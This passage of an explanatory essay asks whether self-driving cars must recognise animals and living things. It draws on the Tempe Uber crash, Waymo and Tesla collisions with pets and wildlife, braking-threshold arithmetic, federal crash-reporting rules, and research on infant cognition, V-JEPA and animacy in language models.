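| Validation scenes, familiar objects only | 79.5 | 82.9 | 81.2 |
| Test scenes, all objects | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| Test scenes, familiar objects, ignoring reports that match no object | 74.0 | 88.0 | 81.0 |
| Test scenes, new objects, ignoring reports that match no object | 71.4 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| Test scenes, new objects, counting every false report | 65.2 | 34.5 | 49.9 |

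The network did nearly as well on new harmful objects as on familiar ones. The poor figure of 34.5 comes largely from reports of harmless objects in the background, which would hardly affect the driving. When the network confused the two labels, it most often called a harmless object harmful one or two frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) early, a small error on the safe side.

It is less clear whether the new labels helped. Once a detector has located an object, a short calculation can check whether it overlaps the zone, so the hard part is locating unfamiliar objects. Taha and colleagues didn't compare their network with a version that trains the same detector on the single label "object" and then does this calculation. They also didn't compare it with other methods for unfamiliar objects, because the usual measures don't fit their approach.

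For animals, the definition of harm is the bigger problem. By this definition, a dog on the pavement ten metres ahead is harmless because it is outside the zone, just like a bin bag in the same place. The dog becomes harmful when it enters the lane, by which time the car can no longer stop. Taha and colleagues acknowledge that harm also depends on what the object is, and present the zone as a proof of concept. But a better measure would have to include whether the object can move by itself, which would again require classifying it.

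### The Tempe crash

A car can detect a solid object early and still hit it if the software gets the object's future path wrong. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

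The crash report from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, shows how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
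| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's past positions, which were evidence that she was crossing, and treated her as a new object. It gave "other" objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers almost eight metres in 5.6 seconds, nearly the width of two lanes on that road.

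Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never gave her that label.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because the company worried about false alarms. After that second, the software began only a gentle slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. If the brakes had reached the 7-metre limit immediately, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph.

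The crash arguably supports ignoring labels. The car first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, and at its speed it could have stopped in about 40 metres. A tracker that kept her past positions regardless of her label could have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber later changed its software to keep past positions.

But Uber also made the software consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, which relies on knowledge about pedestrians. In Uber's simulation, the new software labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. It tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which one was needed. If she had been standing at the kerb before stepping out, a tracker without labels would have had no motion to extrapolate until she moved.

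### A stationary dog and a stationary box

A car that uses only measured speed will predict that both a box and a dog standing at the kerb will stay where they are. That is nearly always right for the box, but the dog may step out.

Suppose the dog steps out when the car is 12 metres away. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car doing 30 mph hits the dog at about 23 mph. A car doing 20 mph stops in about ten metres, before it reaches the dog. So the car should pass the dog at 20 mph or less, but it gains nothing by slowing down for the box.

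A car that doesn't classify objects has to pass a dog standing beside the lane at the same speed as it would pass a bin. If it assumes that stationary objects will stay still, it passes the dog too fast, but if it assumes that any of them might move into the lane, it has to drive very slowly past every bin, box and signpost. Avoiding everything solid works for objects already in the lane, but for objects beside the lane, the car needs at least an estimate of whether they are alive.

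### How likely must a living thing be?

The estimate needn't be certain. Suppose an object lying in the lane is either an empty bag or a living thing, and the car will hit it unless the car brakes. Hitting the bag would do no damage. Let *p* be the probability that the object is alive, *C* the harm done by braking needlessly, and *H* the harm that braking avoids if the object is alive.

If the car brakes, its average cost is (1 − p)C, because the braking is needless only if the object is a bag. If it drives on, the average cost is pH. Braking is therefore better when

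pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, if H is a hundred times C, and about 9% if H is ten times C. At either threshold, the car should often brake for an object that is probably a bag.

The rule works only if the network's probabilities are accurate. Of the objects it gives a 1% chance of being alive, about one in 100 should be alive. If three in 100 are, the network is understating the chance threefold, and the car will drive on at a reported 0.5% when it should brake. Checking the probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 objects correctly rated at 1%, the number of living things could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 16 by chance. The probabilities must also be accurate for unfamiliar animals, on which classifiers are least reliable.

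The rule also assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If the car is so close that braking would prevent only a quarter of the harm, H falls to 25 times C and the threshold rises to nearly 4%. At Tempe, late braking would still have been worthwhile, because a person is much more likely to survive being hit at 18 mph than at 39 mph.

At the kerb, the car also has to allow for the chance that the animal never enters the road. If a shape has a 20% chance of being a dog, and 1 in 50 dogs steps into the road, the chance of a collision is 0.4%, which is too low to justify hard braking. But if easing off has a twentieth of the downside and prevents half of the harm, it is justified above a threshold of about 0.1%, so the car should slow down.

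### Small animals and cars behind

The value of H for an animal depends partly on how much its life counts, which designers have to decide. Even if they value only human life, a moose gets some protection, because hitting one can kill the people in the car. Hitting a squirrel poses almost no danger to them, so if designers give its life no value, the car will not brake for it, however well the software recognises squirrels.

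Designers can also make this choice without writing down a number. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. A network trained to imitate human drivers would learn to brake for squirrels about as often as those drivers do.

C can also change from moment to moment, because a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. Suppose the harm is 10,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 1,000 for a rear-end crash, 100 for hitting a small dog and 10 for hitting a squirrel. Suppose also that hard braking causes a rear-end crash once in 1,000 times when the next car is far back, and once in 20 times when it is close. The average cost of braking is then 1 or 50. Braking for a real animal carries the same risk, so H is the harm of hitting the animal minus that cost. (All of these values are invented.)

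| What the object might be | Threshold, next car far back | Threshold, next car close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Small dog | 1% | 50% |
| Squirrel | 10% | Never brake hard |

The car should brake on slight evidence of a pedestrian, even if another car is following closely, but whether it should brake for a possible dog depends mostly on the car behind. Under these values, the software needs to distinguish people from dogs as well as living things from objects.

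Rear-end crashes are a concern for self-driving cars. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The count doesn't show how many of these 25 followed needless braking, and cars with human drivers get hit from behind too.

### Phantom braking

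Drivers call it *phantom braking* when a car brakes for a danger that isn't there. A 1% threshold would cause a lot of it, because about 99 of every 100 objects just above the threshold are not alive. A car that met ten such objects an hour would brake hard for all of them, but only about one every ten hours would be alive.

The rule already includes the harm from each needless stop, but it treats that harm as fixed. In practice, each stop probably does more harm when stops are frequent. Passengers may put up with one sudden stop a month but not ten an hour, and people who can switch the system off may do so, which also removes its protection when the danger is real.

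Designers can reduce the problem by making the car wait for better evidence, as Uber did, but at 43 mph a car travels about 19 metres during a one-second wait. After the crash, Uber shortened the wait in steps and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph. At that speed, braking at Uber's old braking limit stops a car in about nine metres, compared with 29 metres at 45 mph, so the software has more time to track an object before the car must brake.

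## What collisions with animals show

Robotaxis have hit dogs, cats, a raccoon and a deer on public roads. But a car can hit an animal for several reasons, and only some involve failing to recognise it. The table lists five causes and what the car's recordings would show for each.

| Cause | What the car's recordings would show |
|---|---|
| Not sensed | Too few pixels, laser points or radar echoes to detect the animal |
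| Sensed but misclassified | Usable readings, but the software treated the animal as background or as something harmless |
| Motion mispredicted | The right label, but a predicted path that stayed out of the car's way |
| Too late to stop | The right label and path, but less distance than the car needed to brake |
| Given low priority | A predicted collision, and a decision not to brake hard |

The companies hold these recordings, so everyone else has to rely on company statements, witnesses, a few videos and short federal crash reports, which seldom establish the cause.

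### Animals that appear too close

At 25 mph, a car covers 11.18 metres per second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs this distance to stop:

11.18 × 0.5 + 11.18² / (2 × 7) = 5.6 + 8.9 = 14.5 metres

If a dog runs out 10 metres ahead and stays in the lane, the car will hit it at about 18 mph, however well the software classifies dogs. If the dog appears less than 5.6 metres ahead, the car will hit it before the brakes come on.

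The Waymo car that killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023 was travelling at about 23 mph, so it would have needed nearly 13 metres to stop. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the safety driver said they could not see it. Waymo says its software did detect the dog.

Waymo also reconstructed the collision in simulation, using a model of an always-attentive human driver, and concluded that it was unavoidable. This suggests that the dog appeared too late for the car to stop. But Waymo didn't say in its public statement when the software identified the dog. If the dog was in view for a second and the software took half a second to classify it, slow classification contributed to the collision, because the car travelled about five metres in that half-second.

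More figures are available for a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran from behind a tall SUV near a Santa Monica elementary school during drop-off. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement. AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child* reproduces the company's statement, which says that the software detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

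With the same response time and braking as before, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 7.4 metres to slow to 6 mph and 7.9 metres to stop. On those assumptions, the child came into view about 7.4 metres ahead, and another half metre would have prevented the collision.

Waymo, citing its peer-reviewed model, says a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That speed is consistent with a driver who has the same 7.4 metres and takes about 0.8 seconds to start braking. But the comparison seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who had slowed to 13 mph because of them would have stopped in about seven metres, even with a 0.8-second reaction time.

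NHTSA opened an investigation. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that Waymo had notified the agency on the day of the collision and published its own account five days later. If that account is accurate, the car classified the child correctly, and the remaining question is whether it should have slowed down for children it couldn't yet detect. The same question arises when a parked van could be hiding a dog.

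### The cat under the car

In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known corner-shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away.

Other accounts contradict this. The Arizona Daily Star reports that two witnesses saw KitKat sit in front of the stopped car for about seven seconds, then walk underneath as it pulled away. According to the Los Angeles Times, video shows the cat under the car for several seconds before the car moved, while a woman crouched beside it and tried to lure him out.

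The car was stationary and could have stayed where it was, so stopping distance can't explain this collision. If the cat sat in front of the car for seven seconds, and the car processed ten frames a second, it had about 70 frames in which to detect him.

The cat may still have been out of view. Suppose a roof sensor is 1.8 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front of the car, and the bonnet is a metre high. The bonnet then hides a 25-centimetre-tall cat sitting within about 1.9 metres of the bumper. Sensors mounted lower can cover that area but may not cover the space under the car.

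If the software did detect the cat, it may have discarded him when he went out of view. A tracker that drops an object as soon as it disappears will treat the road as clear, even though the animal is probably still there. That error is closest to mispredicted motion. A better tracker would have kept tracking the cat until it had evidence that he had left. The car could also have treated the crouching woman as a sign that something was wrong, as critics said a human driver easily would have.

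None of these accounts establishes whether the car detected the cat. But KitKat's death is the case where better perception would most clearly have helped, because the car only had to wait.

### A dog and a duck

A few weeks later, at about 8 pm on a Sunday, a Waymo car with a family on board ran over a small, unleashed dog at a San Francisco junction. Waldron, a reporter for the local news site Mission Local, quotes a passenger who heard yelping but hadn't seen the dog before the impact. Waymo told Waldron that its car had "made contact with" the dog but, unlike in its 2023 statement, didn't say whether the software had detected the animal.

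Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish article from October 2026, reports that the dog's hip was badly injured and that its owners had it put down because they couldn't afford the treatment. It also reports that Waymo explained both this collision and KitKat's death by saying the animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles. That could mean the car didn't sense the dog or detected it too late. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of the five causes.

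In spring 2026, a test car from the self-driving company Avride killed a duck near a lake in Austin. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who said the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". The resident also said the car had run a stop sign, which Avride denied, citing the car's data. The company said it was investigating and would temporarily keep its cars off the roads around the lake.

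If the car really didn't slow down, it may have failed to detect the duck, or it may equally have detected it but assigned it too low a priority to brake. A witness couldn't tell which had happened. The person in the driver's seat apparently didn't brake either.

### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

Tesla's robotaxis have cameras but no lidar or radar. In early October 2026, the company extended its Austin service by an hour, to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the main remaining problem was running over pets that are hard to see at night, and described the task as "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Popa (2026) points out in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

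Musk has an incentive to play down weaknesses in his own cars, so his admission is fairly good evidence that this one is real. It doesn't show how often the cars miss an animal. Of the five causes, he seems to be describing the one where the cameras barely sense the animal.

The main difficulty is the kitten's contrast with the road, not its size. On the camera described earlier, with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, a kitten 15 centimetres tall would be about 19 pixels high at 14.5 metres, the stopping distance from 25 mph. But if its fur reflects nearly as much light as the tarmac, those pixels hardly differ from the ones around them.

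Suppose each pixel catches 100 photons from the tarmac or 105 from the kitten. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, which is 10 here, so one pixel can't reveal the kitten. Averaged over the 400 or so pixels that the kitten covers, the random variation falls to about 0.5, and a difference of 5 is easy to detect. In light 100 times dimmer, the difference is only 0.05, the same as the random variation in the average, and the kitten is lost. (The photon counts are invented.)

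Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk also claims ordinary cameras see very well in the dark if the AI works from photon counts. The arithmetic partly supports this, at least in moderately dim light. But real tarmac has stains and shadows that differ from their surroundings by much more than 5%, and a network must also tell a kitten from these. Potter notes that Musk was describing what the software might achieve, not how the Austin cars perform now.

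If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about three rows of beams would hit the kitten at 14.5 metres, day or night. That may be too few to identify a kitten, but it could be enough to detect that something is in the road.

Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, whose cars use lidar, argues that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early, however much driving data they train on. Waymo competes with companies that use camera-only systems, but his argument is sound when the animal doesn't appear in the camera image.

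NHTSA is also investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility that involved the company's driver-assistance software. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that by 12 October Musk was promoting an update designed to detect animals in difficult conditions at night. To show that the update works, Tesla would need to publish how often its software detects animals on dark roads, and how often it raises false alarms, before and after the update.

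### What the federal reports count

By December 2025, NHTSA's records included at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals since 2021, according to the Arizona Daily Star. At least four more have happened since then. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a web copy of a report Waymo submitted in July 2026, lists a collision with an "Animal" at 11:18 pm. The table gives five others from the same website. The stopping distances assume the same half-second response and braking as before.

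| Report | Animal | Place and date | Time | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Does the account mention slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30270-11698 | Domestic animal | Austin, September 2025 | 2:45 am | 16 mph | 7 m | No |
| 30270-11840 | Domestic animal | Austin, September 2025 | 11:34 pm | 26 mph | 15 m | No |
| 30270-13663 | Raccoon | Del Valle, Texas, January 2026 | 3:02 am | 49 mph | 45 m | Yes |
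| 30270-15249 | Deer | Burlingame, California, May 2026 | 1:03 am | 48 mph | 44 m | No |
| 30270-15002 | Domestic animal | Los Angeles, May 2026 | 1:15 pm | 28 mph | 17 m | Yes |

The companies write these accounts themselves. Where the car slowed, it must have detected something, but the report doesn't show whether it braked as hard as it could. Hard braking at 49 mph for a raccoon could cause a worse crash, so the software may have limited the braking. Where the account doesn't mention slowing, the car may have missed the animal or had no time to respond. The second explanation is plausible for both Austin animals, which came out from beside parked vehicles.

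The reporting rules also affect the count of animal collisions. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a driverless car needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user". The order defines a vulnerable road user as a person, and none of its definitions mentions animals.

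Collisions with animals usually fall under a separate rule for property damage, with reports due by the middle of the following month. The company must report damage likely to exceed $1,000. It must also report smaller amounts if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object, according to a supporting document on OMB.report, a website that hosts federal paperwork. A car that hits a dog is normally the only vehicle involved, so even slight damage should lead to a report.

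If a car runs over a wild animal, such as a squirrel or a duck, and suffers no damage, the company probably doesn't have to report it, since nobody owns the animal. A pet may be different if it counts as property. A 2023 California crash report listed a dead dog under property damage.

The duty to report also begins only when the company learns of the collision. An empty robotaxi could run over a small animal at night without its software detecting the impact, and if nobody saw it, the company would not report it. The duck's death became known through a post in a neighbourhood Facebook group.

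### Why the count can't be turned into a fair comparison

A video from June 2025 shows a Waymo car braking as dogs and children chase a ball. The car responded in time, but it might have braked for the children, the dogs or simply anything moving towards its path. Companies don't have to report such near misses to NHTSA, so nobody outside the companies knows how many animals their cars avoid. Waymo's 14 collisions would be 7% of 200 close encounters with animals, but only 0.07% of 20,000.

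Miles driven are an imperfect substitute for encounters with animals. Waymo's cars drove 170 million driverless miles through December 2025, or about 12 million for each of the 14 collisions. At that rate, there would have been about 22 collisions by June 2026, when Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles. This estimate is rough because the federal collision count can include cars with a safety driver, but the mileage total excludes them.

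NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage or the number of cars they operate. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it warns that the crash counts aren't adjusted for either. A useful comparison would also need mileage by area and hour, since a car driving through deer country at 1 am faces a different risk from one in a city centre at noon.

Human drivers hit millions of animals a year. If they hit two million in the United States, where they drive about 3 trillion miles a year, they hit one every 1.5 million miles, which is eight times Waymo's reported rate. But humans do far more of their driving on rural roads, where deer are common, and the two counts cover different kinds of collision. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that around half of crashes go unreported, and drivers have even less reason to report hitting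 a squirrel.

Waymo says nobody can currently estimate a comparable human crash rate with much certainty for impacts that change a car's speed by less than 1 mph. Nearly all collisions with cats and dogs fall in that range. For example, a 2,200-kilogram car that hits an 11-kilogram dog at 25 mph slows by only about 0.1 mph.

When Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026, he was comparing two fleets that differed in size and operating hours. Waymo had about 4,000 driverless cars running day and night. Tesla's Austin fleet was down to about 17 cars in August, and the service stopped at 11 pm. Of the six Waymo collisions described above, five happened between 11 pm and just after 3 am.

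AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with the help of AI, gives Tesla's own figure of 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026. At Waymo's rate of one reported animal collision every 12 million miles, Tesla's cars would average about 0.26 such collisions over that distance. Even if they were no better than Waymo's at avoiding animals, they would have a 77% chance of hitting none.

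## Does the distinction need knowledge that data cannot supply?

Collision records can't show whether a car that hit an animal needed more examples or something that examples don't provide. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that more examples would be enough. She explained why in a 2019 essay for Aeon, which The Next Web republished in 2021 as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*.

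Mitchell asks the reader to imagine driving round a bend and seeing something in the road. A driver would go straight over a torn paper bag but would probably stop for a dog. Most would keep going towards a flock of pigeons, knowing that the birds will fly off. They might drive through a pile of snow but steer round a snowman. Drivers can handle these cases without being trained for each one because they know roughly what such things are and what will happen next.

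Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues took a similar view of machine learning in general in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that machines should build on intuitive ideas about physical objects and other minds, as children do. Applied to driving, the argument has four premises:

1. Roads keep producing situations unlike those in the training data.
2. People handle these situations with *core knowledge*, a basic understanding of objects and agents that appears in infancy. (An agent is a being that acts on intentions.)
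3. Networks that learn statistical patterns from examples lack this knowledge.
4. More examples will not supply it.

If all four are true, a car that learns only from examples will keep making mistakes that no person would make. Mitchell hedges the fourth, writing that more training data "probably" won't solve the problem. She also defines core knowledge as knowledge that people are born with *or* learn by living in the world. What people learn by living in the world comes from experience, so her doubt is about the kind of experience a machine gets and the kind of learner it is. She thinks machines need the right innate knowledge, the right learning architecture, and a chance to grow up actively in the world.

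### Surprises with ordinary answers

Few people dispute that unexpected situations keep occurring on the road, and Koopman's heavy-tail argument is a reason to expect them for a long time. But a situation can look unfamiliar and still call for an ordinary response, because a car can only do a few things, such as carry on, ease off, brake, steer around something or wait.

Other surprises depend on how things are connected. In Mitchell's example, a driver who sees a ball bounce into the road can infer that a child or a dog may follow. A fleet could learn that pattern from recordings, because children and dogs often chase balls. The woman who crouched beside the Waymo car to lure out KitKat is a harder case. Engineers could add examples of people crouching by the bumper, but the next person might wave, lie down to look underneath, or stand holding an empty leash. Someone who understands that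 people act for reasons doesn't need a separate example of each behavior.

### What 11-month-olds expect

Lake and others have tested whether networks have this kind of understanding. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) created the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a set of short silent animations in which a simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid towards objects. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues then showed some of these animations to infants and to three neural networks.

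Each test shows eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then two possible endings. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so the researchers measured how long they looked at each ending. They ran 288 sessions over Zoom with 58 infants aged about 11 months. The networks first trained on thousands of simpler videos from the same grid world. Two learned to predict the agent's next move, and the third learned to predict the next video frame. The researchers used each network's largest prediction error on an ending as the counterpart of an infant's looking time.

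The *p*-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no preference for either ending.

| Task | Ending that should surprise | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to a new object after the two objects swap places | Looked longer (p = 0.049) | Larger error for the opposite ending |
| Multi-agent | The original agent, not a newcomer, goes to a new object | Looked longer at the newcomer (p = 0.071) | The video network failed |
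| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to a new object although it can still reach its usual one | No difference (p = 0.891) | The video network seemed to succeed, probably by a simpler rule |
| Efficient agent | An agent that took efficient routes now takes a detour | Looked longer (p = 0.008) | Larger error, as expected |
| Inefficient agent | Neither | No clear difference (p = 0.119) | Larger error when the agent became efficient |
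| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference (p = 0.853) | Larger error, but only with no barrier in view |

Stojnic and colleagues conclude that infants comprehensively understand agents as rational and goal-directed, and that the networks failed to capture this understanding. The infants' results are weaker than this conclusion suggests. The infants clearly looked longer at the surprising ending in only two of the six tasks, and one of those results barely passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Earlier infant studies support both results, and the researchers offer sensible explanations for the other four. For example, the infants had never handled the key, and babies recognise tool use more easily when they know what the tool does.

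The goal-directed task best shows what core knowledge might contribute. In the first eight videos, the agent always goes to the same object, which stays in about the same place. "It wants that object" and "it goes to that spot" fit these videos equally well. When the objects swap places, infants expect the agent to go to the same object, but the networks predicted that it would return to the same spot. They had learned the wrong rule, as in shortcut learning. Their training videos did include agents that kept going to one object as its location changed, but only with both objects very close to the agent. The networks didn't generalize this to longer distances.

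But these three networks learned about agents only from a grid world, so their failure doesn't show what a network trained on millions of hours of real video would do. The benchmark also tests goals and efficiency, which are more advanced aspects of agency than a car needs to recognize. Every agent in it moves by itself, so it doesn't test whether a network can tell which objects are able to do so.

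A program can also approach the benchmark with built-in assumptions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents one that starts with a model of how agents choose goals and updates it as it watches them. Stojnic and colleagues accept that such programs have worked on similar tasks, but warn that extending them to video in general isn't straightforward. A car would have the same difficulty, because it has to find the agents in its camera images before it can reason about them.

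### Learning by prediction

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and his colleagues think a network can acquire core knowledge by training on ordinary video to predict the parts hidden from it, so engineers don't have to build that knowledge in. Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a network called V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

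During training, the software hides part of a video. One half of V-JEPA, the encoder, turns the video into features, and the other half predicts the features of the hidden part. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. After training, the researchers showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each moment they calculated

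surprise = distance between the predicted features and the actual features

and counted the pair as correct if the impossible video produced more surprise.

V-JEPA scored 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, compared with 50% for chance. Versions trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. A network that predicts pixels and two large models that answer in text did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was good at object permanence, but showed no clear improvement over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video shown before each prediction to suit each test, so the scores are the best the network could achieve.

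A harder benchmark, IntPhys2, adds realistic shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a network learns physics better from video shot from a child's point of view than from internet video. They trained a V-JEPA network on recordings from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

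| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from the children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours from mixed sources | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 3,600 times as much video as the network that learned from the children's cameras, but scored only two points higher. This seriously weakens the view that more video of the same kind will be enough. V-JEPA also succeeded on IntPhys but not on harder scenes, which partly confirms a prediction in Mitchell's essay that a program might pass tests designed for infants without having the general ability behind the infants' answers. Mitchell had in mind a program trained for the test, though, and V-JEPA hadn't trained on IntPhys.

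That reply is risky, because if every passed test counts as a trick, no result could ever count against her. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), which summarizes a workshop on machine understanding, includes a fairer standard. Some participants wanted researchers to keep creating new benchmarks and to test published systems on them.

The poor scores also leave open the possibility that some network could learn physics from a child's experience. Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the recordings leave out the child's own actions. Frank and Yamins (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, report that a model with a different design, which separates how things look from how they move, became competent on several tests of physical understanding after learning from one child's first-person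 experience. The design of the learner may therefore matter more than the amount of video.

### Surprise at the wrong thing

A network can also contain some physical knowledge that its predictions don't reflect. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half of them the ball stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only if the platform is there, and in the other half it kept falling, which is possible only over the gap.

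V-JEPA 2's error was larger on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was under it, so the network was responding to the motion and not to the support. When the researchers used a single error threshold to label videos "impossible", the labels were right 53.9% of the time, and about 69% of the possible videos were wrongly labelled impossible. On IntPhys2, a simple classifier using the network's internal features told possible events from impossible ones 57.9% of the time. This is only a little better than guessing, but it suggests that the features carry some information about physics.

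All these experiments with V-JEPA test physical objects, not animals. A more relevant test would show a network a dog and a box, both motionless at a kerb, and then show each of them starting to move. A network that had learned which things can move by themselves should have a much larger prediction error for the box. Boxes don't start moving by themselves in real recordings, so researchers would have to edit or simulate the videos.

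Mitchell would probably add that watching isn't enough, since babies learn by acting and testing their ideas. Su and colleagues also suspect that a learner needs data about its own movements. Driving logs record how the car steered and braked and what happened next, so they contain this data. But a car on a public road can't experiment as a baby does, so it can't drive at a bag to see whether the bag moves out of the way.

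### Language models and the talking apple pie

Text is another source of knowledge about what can move. Language models are trained on many sentences in which dogs run and boxes don't, and researchers have tested how much the models learned from them.

*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) tested seven models on choosing the acceptable sentence from pairs such as "Beth scares Roger" and "A carriage scares Roger". GPT-4 beat the human score on active sentences like these and came very close to it on passive ones. The smaller models scored about 20 percentage points below people on average.

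They also gave the models stories in which an apple pie chats with a granny and shares a recipe, and asked for ratings of how surprising the pie was, from 0 to 30, as each story went on. People's brain activity shows surprise when they first hear such stories, but they soon adapt. The models' ratings also started high and fell, though only the largest models ended up rating the pie as no more surprising than a person in the same role. So these models can use context in addition to a fixed list of animate words.

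A model could score well on the sentence test by preferring people to everything else, including animals. This flaw matters for a car, which has to recognize animals too. In one of the printed examples, the acceptable sentence is "Galileo is concealed by the woman" and the unacceptable one is "Galileo is concealed by the horse". In another, the wrong answer is a mouse.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four smaller models for the parts that handle animacy. They used pairs of unfinished sentences in which the first calls for a person and the second for a thing, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". For each sentence, they averaged the model's scores for about 450 words for people and subtracted its average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A pair counted as correct if the result was positive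 for the first sentence and negative for the second. The models got 45% to 50% of pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing.

For the pairs that a model got right, they searched for a *circuit*, a small set of internal connections that produces the preference. They ran the second sentence through the model but copied in the activity of the chosen connections from the first, then calculated

faithfulness = (score after copying − second score) / (first score − second score)

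Suppose the first sentence scores 2 and the second scores −1. If copying raises the second score to 1.55, it closes 2.55 of the 3-point gap, so faithfulness is 85%. Qwen 3 reached that level with 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed 7% to 13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections destroyed the effect in every model.

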